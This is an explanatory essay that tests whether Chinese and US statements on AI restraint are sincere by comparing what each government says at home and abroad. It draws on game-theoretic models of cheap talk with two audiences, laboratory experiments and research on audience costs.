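# Comparing what China and the United States say about AI at home and abroad as a test of sincerity

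## What the consistency test is and what it assumes

On 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, US President Donald Trump told the other leaders that the United States would not let regulation stifle AI, and Chinese President Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should keep AI under human control. What can an observer infer from either man's words about what his government will do?

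China sounds more willing than the United States to hold back on AI, but what a government says may not show what it intends. A government that intends to race also has reason to call for caution, especially if it is behind and wants the leader to slow down. One that would accept limits has reason to sound unwilling, since reluctance may win it better terms in a negotiation. One way to judge whether a government means what it tells foreigners is to check whether it tells its own people and officials the same, which is called the consistency test. A government's home message is what it says mainly to its own public, party or officials, and its foreign message is what it says mainly to other governments. The intended audience decides which it is, regardless of the language used.

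Even one day's remarks are hard to classify. Trump also said that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management, according to the White House press pool reports in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi's call for human control comes from the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), but when he addressed the whole summit, he praised AI as an engine of growth and urged wider use of it. IANS reports that Trump rejected "robust" regulation, while the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he rejected "globalist" regulation, which would be a narrower refusal, aimed at international rules.

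### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make or break. A costly signal is a statement or act that a government with other intentions would find too costly to imitate. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces the idea to the economist Michael Spence, whose 1973 model of the job market treated education as a signal of ability even if it made nobody more productive. Employers can still learn from a degree if weaker candidates find it too hard to get. The size of a signal's cost therefore matters less than whether a bluffer would bear a higher cost than an honest sender, or benefit less from sending it.

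It also matters which intention a costly action is evidence of. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' use of American AI chips housed in five other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The rule may well cost American chipmakers sales. If so, it is a costly signal that the United States wants to stay ahead of China, but it is little evidence of whether the United States would slow its own AI development.

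Restraint means choosing not to develop, deploy or use an AI capability as fast or as far as one could. Reassurance means signalling that one's intentions are limited. Most signalling theory developed around the opposite problem of making threats believable, where observers worry that a state is only pretending to be willing to fight. When a state offers reassurance, they worry instead that it is ambitious and only pretending that its aims are limited.

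In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) set out the two classic ways of making a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands by committing themselves in front of an audience that will punish them later if they go back on their word (an audience cost). Or they can sink costs by incurring them up front, whatever happens next, as when they mobilize troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon also noted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

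Fearon's two methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek combined these two properties to get four mechanisms, adding installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | An AI example from CSET |
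|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender that breaks its word pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

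A public statement alone can only tie hands, because the other three mechanisms need money, law or equipment. A government can announce that it will spend money, but Quek points out that announcing a military base does not yet sink any costs. The announcement commits the government to future payments, and if the government might later stop paying, it needs some hand-tying to make that commitment believable. The consistency test therefore depends heavily on what happens to leaders and officials after a speech.

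Small costs may add little to a message's credibility. In December 2017 Quek gave 1,707 American adults a story in which Country X threatens war over a piece of territory. The threat cost X either nothing, or 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants rated how likely X was to follow through. For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a low-cost threat was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only at the high cost. Reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low. The participants were members of the public judging an invented threat, so the numbers do not transfer to diplomats judging a promise about AI. Still, if foreign readers are like Quek's participants, a message to a home audience that brings a leader only minor complaints will look to them much like cheap talk.

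### Signals of restraint when the stakes are very high

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses these ideas most directly for AI. It examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. This is a narrower kind of restraint than going slowly. A government could build AI as fast as it can and still be restrained in this sense, provided it did not then threaten its rivals' survival.

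The model has two states. State A is about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but State B does not. A sends a signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. War reduces each side's payoff by *c*. Exploiting the advantage is worth *V* to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

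Suppose A ties its hands, so that it suffers a penalty *m* if it exploits the advantage. An aggressive A would then get *V* − *m* from breaking its word and zero from keeping it, so it keeps its word only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. Both kinds of state will send this signal, because both want to avoid the war, so B learns nothing about which kind it faces. Any safety B has comes from a penalty large enough to deter even an aggressive A.

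Sunk costs work less well as a signal. Once A has spent the money, it can't recover it by showing restraint, so an aggressive A still gains *V* by exploiting its advantage. An aggressive A would also spend any amount that a restrained A would spend to avoid the war, because it expects to gain more afterwards. Patell and Guest get a tied-hands signal to separate the two types only by adding the condition that an aggressive state considers leaving its advantage unused at least as bad as an early war. Even then, the penalty must exceed *V* by at least the cost of the war.

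This matters for the consistency test because a restrained message at home could be useful in two ways. It could reveal what a government wants, or make it harder for the government to do what it wants. A rival would welcome the second effect even if the government was lying.

Patell and Guest add two problems that limit any signal sent today. In what they call the power shift problem, a penalty that looks heavy now may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that intentions change. Officials leave, leaders change their minds, and power may change them further, so two matching statements from 2026 are at best evidence of a country's intentions that year.

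So far this has been the hard case, in which the rival is sure that the advantage is coming and that its owner would abuse it. Real governments are less certain of both, and Patell and Guest think modest evidence could then be enough to keep a worried rival from starting a war. They class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but allow that a rival may learn something when officials keep stressing the same goals: "this evidence is noisy, but it is not valueless". They mean repetition in diplomacy over time, whereas the consistency test relies on repetition across audiences, so it needs a separate argument.

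### The argument, step by step

1. A government's intentions about AI are private, and it may gain by misdescribing them. This step assumes that there is a settled intention to find. Ministries, armed forces and party factions may want different things, and the leader may not have decided.

2. What the government tells other governments is cheap, because they have few ways of punishing a broken assurance. This assumes that nothing else hangs on the statement. If the promise is part of an agreement with inspections, it is already more than cheap talk.

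3. What the government tells its own side has consequences. Officials write budgets by it, agencies take it as guidance, and voters or party members form expectations. Here the assumptions pile up. The home audience has to hear the message, believe it and act on it. The text has to speak for the leadership, as a decision of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee does and a newspaper column that the censors merely let through does not. And the government has to have some hold over the people who build AI, which is far from automatic: CSET notes that private companies lead much of the innovation and may have different motives from their home state. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* accordingly lists joint messaging and action by government and industry as a potentially powerful source of costly signals.

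4. A racing government would therefore pay a price for preaching restraint at home, since some of its own officials would take it at its word and slow down. A restrained government would pay less, because it wants them to slow down. So a restrained home message is harder to fake than a restrained foreign one. This assumes that a racing government has no quiet way of undoing its own message, such as a secret order to carry on. It also assumes that the price is large next to what the government would gain by lulling its rival.

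5. An observer who finds the same restraint at home and abroad should therefore think it likelier that the government will hold back, and an observer who finds it only abroad should think it less likely. The second half of this step needs an extra assumption, that restrained governments usually say so at home. One that faces nationalist voters or a hawkish army may prefer not to.

The test depends most on step 4, which is also the step most doubtful under Patell and Guest's model. If deceiving a rival would give a government an overwhelming advantage, some confusion among its own officials is a minor drawback. If the gain would be smaller, such as a few months' lead or a better position in trade talks, that confusion has a fair chance of affecting the government's decision.

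A second argument for the test, easily confused with the first, is that home messages are candid because the government is talking to its own side and does not expect foreigners to listen. This depends on audience separation, the degree to which each audience does not hear what the other is told. A government that knows foreign analysts translate its speeches can write them with those analysts in mind. The first argument, that home messages have consequences for the government, does not have this weakness, and a government that wants foreigners to believe it may be happy for them to listen. The two arguments favor different evidence. A secret directive is likely to be candid, and officials will act on it, but voters cannot punish a leader for breaking it. A televised pledge exposes the leader to punishment, but it may also be a performance for viewers abroad.

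### Consistency, sincerity and restraint

Consistency means that two messages match. Sincerity means that what a government says matches what it believes or intends. Restraint concerns what a government does or declines to do. People often substitute one for another, which is a mistake because each pattern of statements in the table has a natural interpretation but also fits a different kind of government from the one that interpretation suggests.

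| Case | Message abroad | Message at home | Natural reading | Another reading of the same words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent restraint | Hold back | Hold back | The government means to hold back | It is racing, and the home message costs it little |
| Consistent racing | Race | Race | The government is racing and admits it | It would accept limits and is raising its price |
| Restraint voiced only abroad | Hold back | Race | The foreign message is a ruse | Leaders mean to hold back and are placating hawks at home |
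| Restraint voiced only at home or in private | Race | Hold back | The government is holding back and does not want rivals to know | Leaders are soothing worried officials and will race anyway |

A country can pass the consistency test by saying both at home and abroad that it intends to race, so a pass is reassuring only when the consistent message is one of restraint. If Trump says in Washington what he said in Shenzhen, he passes, but a rival who hoped for an American slowdown now has less reason to hope for one.

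The last row leads to the opposite mistake. A government may hide its restraint because it fears that a rival would exploit the pause or that opponents at home would call it weak. An observer who treats every mismatch as bad faith will then penalize the restraint they were looking for. The setting of the private statement also matters, because an internal order to delay a project changes what officials do, while a private remark to a foreign diplomat may change nothing.

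## When speaking to two audiences makes a message believable

Step 4 of the argument, that a racing government hurts itself by preaching restraint at home, can hold even when the preaching is cheap talk, meaning that the words have no direct effect on the speaker, because the harm comes from how listeners react. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when a second listener makes cheap talk believable and when a second listener undermines talk that would have been honest in private.

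A message to the rival alone usually isn't believable, because restrained and racing governments both want the rival to relax. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that, in a model of conflict where every kind of speaker prefers a more cooperative listener, messages carry no information if sending them brings no penalty. But if the penalty is even slightly larger for one kind of speaker than for another, messages can become partly informative. A second audience is one possible source of that difference.

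### The model

The speaker knows whether the government is restrained (state 1) or racing (state 2). The two listeners, the rival and the home audience, know only how likely each state is. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the true state. The rival might relax if the government is restrained and speed up if it is racing, while officials at home might plan for a slowdown or a sprint. Neither listener's payoff depends on what the other does.

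The speaker's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each listener. When the rival acts on the truth, a restrained government gets *v*₁ from it and a racing government gets *v*₂. The corresponding payoffs from the home audience are *w*₁ and *w*₂. A listener who takes the wrong action contributes zero, so a negative value means the speaker would rather that listener got it wrong. The message is cheap talk, and the listeners cannot check it. Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, which might also keep a speaker honest.

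Suppose the government talks to the rival in private, and the rival believes what it hears. A restrained government gets *v*₁ by telling the truth and zero by claiming to be racing, so it is honest if *v*₁ ≥ 0. Likewise, a racing government is honest if *v*₂ ≥ 0. The message is credible only if both conditions hold, because if either kind of government would lie, the rival hears the same words from both and learns nothing. A private message to the home audience is credible when *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *w*₂ ≥ 0.

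In public, a single message moves both listeners together. The truth earns a restrained government *v*₁ + *w*₁ and a racing one *v*₂ + *w*₂, while a lie that both listeners believe earns zero. A public message is therefore credible when

*v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0.

If a speaker would be honest with each listener in private, it will also be honest in public, because if it gains nothing by lying to either one, it gains nothing by lying to both. But a public message can be credible even when neither private message would be.

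These conditions show when listeners can reasonably believe a message, but they do not guarantee that listeners will. Every version of the game also has an equilibrium in which the speaker's message carries no information and everyone ignores it.

### A worked example

The payoffs below are invented. Real ones would come from politics, for example from hawkish voters or from officials who set budgets based on what they hear.

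| Who acts on the truth | Restrained government gets | Racing government gets |
|---|---|---|
| The rival | *v*₁ = +2 | *v*₂ = −3 |
| The home audience | *w*₁ = −1 | *w*₂ = +4 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

In private, the rival can't believe a promise of restraint, because a racing government would make the same promise to avoid losing 3. The home audience can't believe a private claim that the government is racing either, because a restrained government would tell its hawks the same thing to avoid losing 1.

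In public, both kinds of government are honest. A restrained government loses 1 at home by telling the truth but gains 2 from the rival. A racing government could lull the rival by claiming restraint, but its own officials would then plan for a slowdown and it would lose the 4 it gets when they plan for a sprint, so it does better to admit that it is racing. Farrell and Gibbons call this pattern mutual discipline. The government is tempted to lie to each audience, but in opposite directions, so a public lie that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other.

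If *w*₂ falls from +4 to +2, perhaps because the officials would keep sprinting regardless of the speech, a racing government gets −1 from telling the truth and zero from claiming restraint to everyone. It therefore claims restraint to everyone. A restrained government does the same, so the rival learns nothing from the matching messages at home and abroad. A consistent message of restraint is informative only if a racing government loses at least as much by misleading its own side as it gains by misleading its rival.

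A government that could speak credibly may still prefer to stay vague. In the earlier example with *w*₂ = +4, if the rival would relax and the home audience would sprint without any message, a restrained government gets 2 by staying vague and 1 by telling the truth, while a racing government gets 4 and 1. Both prefer vagueness, which Farrell and Gibbons describe as remaining "inscrutable", and both have reason to avoid any forum where the audiences listen together. If both audiences assume a race unless told otherwise, a restrained government gets nothing by staying vague and gains by speaking up. So vagueness is weak evidence of racing unless one also knows what each audience would assume without a message.

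### When the second audience helps and when it gets in the way

Now suppose the government wants its own AI companies and agencies to know its plans, whatever they are, because they waste money if they prepare for the wrong policy. Let *w*₁ be +1 and *w*₂ be +4, and leave the rival's values as before. In private, the government is now honest with its home audience but not with the rival. In public, the sums are +3 and +1, so the rival can believe the message too. This effect is called one-sided discipline. For example, the rival can trust a publicly announced limit on the size of AI training runs because the government needs its own companies to plan around it.

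With *w*₂ at +2 instead, the home audience can still believe a private briefing, but a racing government gets −1 from telling the truth in public, so it would rather mislead its own companies than alert the rival. The companies can no longer trust what it says in public because the rival is listening, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion.

The home audience can also subvert honest talk between governments. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that making every statement in treaty negotiations and summit meetings public might leave "only vacuous posturing". Two governments might gain from an honest private discussion of which military uses of AI they would give up, but might not dare to have it in front of their own voters. Counting only public statements would exclude the honest messages in such a case.

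### Separated audiences, translation and leaks

Public talk works in the model because both listeners hear the same message and the speaker knows it. If the audiences are completely separated, the speaker can tell each one something different, and what looks like a public speech becomes two private ones. With the payoffs in the table, a restrained government whose listeners believed it would promise restraint abroad, earning +2, and tell its home audience that it was racing, earning zero instead of −1. A racing government would say the same two things, earning zero instead of −3 abroad and +4 at home.

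So when a translator later compares the two speeches and finds a real contradiction, it doesn't show which kind of government made them. A contradiction is informative only if a restrained government would have spoken differently at home, as it would when *w*₁ is positive. In that case, a rival that secretly listens in can learn the truth. But once the government finds out about the listening, its home message is effectively public, and subversion may follow.

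The domestic and foreign audiences of China and the United States are seldom completely separate. Farrell and Gibbons do not model translation or leaks, but their arithmetic can be extended to cover both. Let *p* be the chance that the rival learns what the government said at home, and assume the government knows *p* and the rival ignores anything the government tells it directly. For a restrained government with the payoffs in the table, honesty at home is then worth −1 + 2*p*, which is non-negative once *p* reaches one half. For a racing government it is worth 4 − 3*p*, which is always positive. The home message therefore becomes credible once it has at least an even chance of reaching the rival.

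Partial leakage can make a message more believable than full publicity does. With *w*₂ at +2, a racing government gains 2 − 3*p* from honesty at home, so it stays honest if *p* is at most two thirds. Between one half and two thirds, both kinds of government tell the truth at home, although neither listener could believe a fully public message. The payoffs are made up, so the exact range means little, but the example shows that more foreign attention can make home messages either more or less honest, depending on the starting level.

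Other models disagree about whether separate messages help the speaker, mainly because the speaker's aims differ between models. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, considers a speaker who needs to win over only some listeners, like a candidate who needs a majority. The speaker can gain credibility with the listeners it needs by telling some of the audience the truth and lying to others. A government seeking support from a few of many foreign governments might be in that position, but one facing a single rival is not.

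*Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) models a chairperson who needs enough votes to launch a project. In private, the chair would tell each member whatever is most likely to persuade them, so the messages add nothing to the fact that the chair proposed the project. Public talk never does worse than private talk in this model. When payoffs change linearly with the state of the world, it does strictly better only if two members each share some interests with the chair but are in conflict with each other. The result applies only loosely to a rival and a home audience, since they do not vote on a common project, but a private promise to a rival fails for the same reason as the chair's private messages.

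Even a complete transcript may not reveal what a government intends. *Subversive Conversations* (Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2025) models two people with common interests who know that an outsider with different interests can read their exchange and object to their decision. By talking back and forth, they can share enough information to reach the decision they prefer without letting the outsider tell whether it goes against his interests. Antic and colleagues conclude that this deniability can survive leaks and hacks. Officials who expect foreign readers could write to one another this way, which weakens the case for treating leaked documents as candid.

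### More than two possible intentions

Real governments can be more or less restrained, and this changes two of the model's results. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) lets the state, here the government's degree of restraint, be any number from 0 to 1. The speaker wants both listeners' actions to equal that number, but each listener wants to go higher or lower by a fixed amount, her bias. In public, the speaker behaves as if facing one listener with the average of the two biases. Suppose a rival would respond to news of a government's AI plans by building up more than the government wants, and the home audience would respond by doing less than the government wants. If the two biases are the same size, however large, they cancel, and the government can tell the whole truth in public.

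Goltsman and Pavlov also show that combining public and private talk can work better than either alone. In one of their examples, one listener shares the speaker's aims exactly and the other has a bias of one quarter. The speaker publicly announces only whether the state is above or below about 0.73. If it is above, the speaker privately tells the friendly listener the exact value. The speaker's expected loss is about 0.129, compared with 0.135 for the best purely public arrangement and 0.146 for the best purely private one. The friendly listener sometimes learns more than the other, but the speaker lies to neither. So for the consistency test, a home document that gives more detail than the foreign message is a much weaker warning sign than one that contradicts it.

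When there are only two possible situations to report, a speaker who can be honest with each of two audiences in private can also be honest with both in public. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) finds that this can fail with three situations, and calls the result mutual subversion. Its example is a fundraiser with two sponsors who share a goal but hate each other's preferred project. For AI, imagine a government that may be planning a strict cap on development, moderate rules or an all-out race. In private, it can credibly tell its rival about a cap and its own hawks about a race, and stay vague with each otherwise. In public, news of a cap would hurt it more with the hawks than it helped with the rival, and news of a race would hurt it more with the rival than it helped with the hawks.

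If the listeners' prior beliefs also lean the wrong way, the government says nothing useful to anyone in public. It tells the rival about restraint only in private and never tells the home audience. Under the consistency test, this pattern would count against the government, even though everything it said was true.

### What people did in the laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) reports the first experiment on the Farrell–Gibbons model, with 48 Princeton students in four sessions of twelve. In each round a computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result only to the speaker, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". Listeners then chose an action, and everyone earned points worth money. The students first played 18 rounds with one listener, covering six sets of payoffs, and then 20 rounds with two listeners who received the same message. Each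 two-listener game combined two of the one-listener games, so comparing them showed the effect of adding a listener. Partners and roles changed at random every round.

With one listener, speakers told the truth and listeners believed them 97% of the time when the theory predicts honesty. When the theory predicts that messages will be uninformative, the rates were 60% for truth-telling and 69% for belief. Both should be 50% in that case, because a message unrelated to the coin is right half the time.

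The table gives the results with two listeners. In the one-sided discipline and subversion games, only listener A could trust the speaker in private.

| Game | Truth told in the two matching private games | Truth told in public | Listener A believed | Listener B believed | Theory for all three public rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with both in private | 97% and 96% | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
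| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% | 97% | 17% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 22% | 69% | 50% |
| Honest with neither, in private or public | 72% and 63% | 56% | 55% | 70% | 50% |

In all ten comparisons between a private game and its public version, speakers' honesty rose, fell or stayed level as Farrell and Gibbons would predict. Mutual discipline had the largest effect, raising truth-telling from about half the time to 94%. The main departure from their theory was in the subversion game, where speakers stayed more honest than they needed to be.

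Listeners did worse, although their behavior fitted the theory in eight of the ten comparisons. In the one-sided discipline game, speakers told the truth 92% of the time, but listener B believed them only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these listeners focused on their own conflict with the speaker and overlooked the other listener, whose presence kept the speaker honest. A rival government would be in listener B's position whenever a promise of restraint is credible only because the government making it is also addressing an audience at home. In the subversion game, listener A made a similar mistake and distrusted messages that were mostly true.

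Listeners believed messages at high rates under mutual discipline, but they had already believed 81% and 85% of messages in the matching private games, when they had no good reason to. Adding the second listener raised belief by 15 percentage points for one listener and by a statistically insignificant 7 for the other. Speakers clearly responded to the second audience, but much of the listeners' trust may have been credulity.

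Mistakes became rarer over the 20 rounds, especially in the games that were hardest to work out. This is encouraging for the theory but less so for diplomacy, where governments seldom get to practise repeatedly with immediate feedback on who lied.

Later experiments found an effect in the same direction but suggest it is smaller. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, also found that public talk disciplines speakers, but much less than the theory predicts. In Li and Peeters (2016), *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, speakers described a market to two firms that might enter it. The messages carried true information and the firms picked it up, but they used it so poorly, perhaps out of caution, that they did no better than without any messages.

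Coin tosses and one-word messages are very different from a leader's speech. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) tested whether this artificial format explains why people in these experiments reveal more than the theory predicts. It doesn't seem to, because people still revealed more than predicted, and still exaggerated, when they wrote in ordinary language.

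A bigger gap between the laboratory and diplomacy is that the students in Battaglini and Makarov's experiment could see the payoffs. A rival government has to guess how much a broken or misleading message would hurt the speaker at home. In the worked example, the difference between +4 and +2 determines whether the rival should believe the message.

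## What governments pay for saying different things to different audiences

The consistency test works only if a racing government loses a lot by misleading its own side. The loss could come from voters or party elites who punish the leader, from other countries that stop trusting the government, or from officials who carry out the wrong policy. Most of the evidence on whether real governments lose that much is about punishment at home, and it comes mainly from cases in which leaders publicly threatened another country and then backed down.

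### Voters and empty threats

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis between two leaders who can attack, escalate or back down at any moment. A leader who backs down loses the prize and also suffers a penalty for having taken a public stand first, called the audience cost. This penalty grows the longer the public confrontation lasts, so a leader who cares little about the prize has reason to quit early, and one who stays in reveals how much it matters. Because democratic leaders can't control whether voters punish them, Fearon expected them to signal their intentions better than dictators do.

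Surveys support part of this. In a 2007 experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz, people disapproved of a hypothetical leader who failed to carry out a threat, saying the leader was inconsistent, incompetent or no longer credible. Tomz found that disapproval grew if the country backed down after fighting had begun, but not if it backed down after only a show of force. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager treats this as a problem for Fearon's model, in which leaders raise the political penalty for backing down step by step before any war.

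Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the same punishment in real crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They found no clear case of a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to take it, which would be the clearest evidence for the theory.

The Suez crisis is their best example of a called bluff. On 30 October 1956, after Egypt had nationalized the Suez Canal and Israel had invaded Egypt, Britain and France gave both sides 12 hours to pull back from the canal. Egypt refused. The British and French attacked, then stopped within about a week under American financial pressure. A few days later, 53% of Britons said they agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis. Eden resigned in January on health grounds, and the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. Critics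 mostly attacked the use of force itself, and few complained that Eden had failed to carry out his threat.

Voters punished President Jimmy Carter for failing to free the American hostages in Iran because they thought his policy was weak. They would probably have done so even if he had never threatened force, since 58% of Americans already wanted stronger action in January 1980, months before he made the threat.

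Defenders of the theory answer that leaders avoid bluffs the public would punish, so the cases that would bring the heaviest punishment never happen. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that the theory needs them to run some risk of punishment. If Snyder and Borghard are right that audiences care mainly about policy, a leader who promises restraint to a rival but keeps racing will be punished at home only if people there wanted restraint.

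### Party elites and nationalist crowds

Chinese voters can't remove their leader, but other senior officials might be able to. Weeks (2008) argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that an autocrat faces audience costs when elites can act together against him, when they think worse of a leader who backs down than of one who never made a threat, and when foreigners can see that his position is at risk. Elites can act together more easily if the leader does not personally control the security services and senior appointments. The colleagues who removed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the secret police, the KGB. Nearly all top officials kept their posts afterwards.

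Weeks tested the argument on military disputes from 1946 to 1999 by checking how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action. With other factors held at typical values, the estimated chance of a military response was about 27% when the challenger was a democracy or a single-party regime, 37% for a military regime and 48% for a personalist one, in which a single ruler controls security and appointments. So rivals seem to take a party state about as seriously as a democracy. The measure is indirect, and Snyder and Borghard cite a review showing that the standard databases contain many disputes in which nobody made a relevant threat. How the finding applies to China also depends on how one classifies its government, because the more Xi personally controls appointments and the security services, the closer it comes to the personalist type, whose leaders have least to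 fear from colleagues.

Beijing can also signal its position by allowing or stopping nationalist protests. Weiss (2013) argued in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that an authoritarian government shows resolve by letting nationalists protest against a foreign country, because the protests could turn into unrest and are hard to repress. They also make it harder for the government to concede. Stopping a protest can signal moderation, since a government that wanted to look immovable could have let it go ahead. This signal doesn't depend on anyone punishing a broken promise, but it works only on issues that would bring nationalists into the streets, and limits on AI may not be one.

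*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments in China on how citizens rate their government's handling of territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other selectively reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, much as audience-cost theory predicts. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. They also approved more when the government justified present restraint by promising future success, or when it stressed past injustices by foreign powers.

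These results make a hawkish domestic message harder to interpret. Even a Chinese leader who really meant to hold back on AI would have good reason to tell people at home that patience now will bring victory later, while sending a milder message abroad.

Another survey experiment, conducted in China in 2015, suggests that leaders can make concessions more popular in several ways. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, a research program on rising powers' foreign policy, approval was higher than for a plain concession when the leader pledged economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's peaceful identity, said conflict would harm development or accepted United Nations mediation. Backing down in the face of American military threats did not raise approval. A Chinese leader could therefore find it easier to win support at home for AI limits by presenting them as a contribution to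 development than as a response to American pressure.

### Breaking a promise of restraint

Leaders look weak when they back down from a threat but may look strong when they break a promise of restraint. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, uses this difference to explain why states find it harder to signal limited aims than to signal a willingness to fight. A hawkish home audience has little reason to punish a leader for abandoning a concession to an adversary. Yoder points to experiments in which audiences penalized leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or did not penalize them at all. Two earlier experiments had suggested that leaders could bind themselves by promising restraint, but later researchers failed to replicate the results.

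In survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that people disapproved when their government broke a commitment or failed to carry out a threat, because they worried about China's international reputation. This finding may not extend to promises of restraint on AI. The commitment in the study concerned UN peacekeeping, so breaking it meant failing to act. A government that breaks a promise to hold back on AI does more than it said it would, and people who want their country to lead may not mind.

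A leader who makes a threat and means it loses nothing by making it hard to back down, but most signals of restraint leave even an honest government worse off in some way. A state that disarms to reassure one rival is also weaker against every other country, and one that spends on defensive weapons when offensive ones are more efficient gets less security for its money. If the United States slowed its AI development to reassure China, it would also be slower relative to every other country. Some restrained governments will therefore send only weak signals, which racing governments can copy more easily.

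Yoder adds two obstacles to reassurance. A rising state with hostile aims has a strong reason to cooperate while it is weak, since cooperation keeps stronger countries from opposing its rise. A rising state's threats, by contrast, become more believable because its willingness to fight will grow with its power. It is also hard to tell which issue a government's behavior is about. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect national identity, which matters little to Washington, or a wish to control trade routes, which matters a great deal, and a government with hostile aims will offer the harmless explanation. This problem is worse for AI, because one data center can serve both economic growth and military planning. Reassurance is still possible despite these obstacles. Yoder bases the comparison on theory and existing research, not on a count of cases.

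For the consistency test, it helps to separate the political harm a leader suffers at home for making a promise from the harm for breaking it. Before a hawkish audience, promising restraint does more harm than breaking the promise. The leader looks weak at once, whether or not they mean what they say, so the promise works more like a sunk cost than like tied hands. In Patell and Guest's model, a sunk cost fails to separate restrained from aggressive governments when the gain from deception is large enough. If the public fears AI and wants it slowed, promising restraint does little harm and breaking the promise does a lot, as the test requires. An observer therefore has to know what the home audience wants before drawing conclusions from what its leaders tell it.

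### Why hawks can afford to promise restraint

On foreign policy in general, the home audience often leans hawkish. Five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites found more hawkish than dovish attitudes, according to another summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, and internet users and elites favored relying on military strength more than other citizens did. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 foreign policy professionals in Washington and surveyed nearly 500. They found a range of views on China, but many participants described "hawkflation", and roughly a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure over their views. An American official who argues for restraint on AI may therefore risk their career even if the public would welcome restraint.

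Leaders with a hawkish record are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation, according to survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019). The experiments tested the old saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that the anti-communist President Richard Nixon could open relations with Beijing because nobody suspected him of softness. Respondents had more confidence in a reconciliation led by a hawk, and tended to see a hawk who attempted one as a moderate.

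Talking about restraint carries less political risk at home for a hawk than for a dove. This makes a hawk's talk weaker evidence of sincerity to a foreign observer, because a hawk who plans to keep racing runs as little risk as one who is sincere. A dove's riskier statement is somewhat better evidence of what the dove wants, but a dove may also be less able to carry it out. A hawk's conciliatory speech may still be informative because it is unexpected, provided that a racing hawk would have no obvious reason to make it, such as a summit or a trade deal that depends on good relations.

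### Other countries and the government's own officials

A government caught contradicting itself might also lose its rival's trust. Yoder doubts that an adversary would punish the dishonesty itself, beyond its response to the broken promise. A rival that already expects the worst has little trust to withdraw. The government loses more when its rival is undecided and could still do something harmful, such as tightening export controls or speeding up its own program. A contradiction may therefore do more damage early in a negotiation than after years of hostility, when it may do almost none.

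Allies could also punish a government that breaks its word to a rival, since it might break its word to them too. Yoder thinks they will do so only if their support matters to the government, they are able to leave, and they dislike its turn away from cooperation. An ally that depends on the United States for its security can't easily leave, and one that fears China may be pleased to see Washington drop a promise of restraint. China has few formal allies that could punish it.

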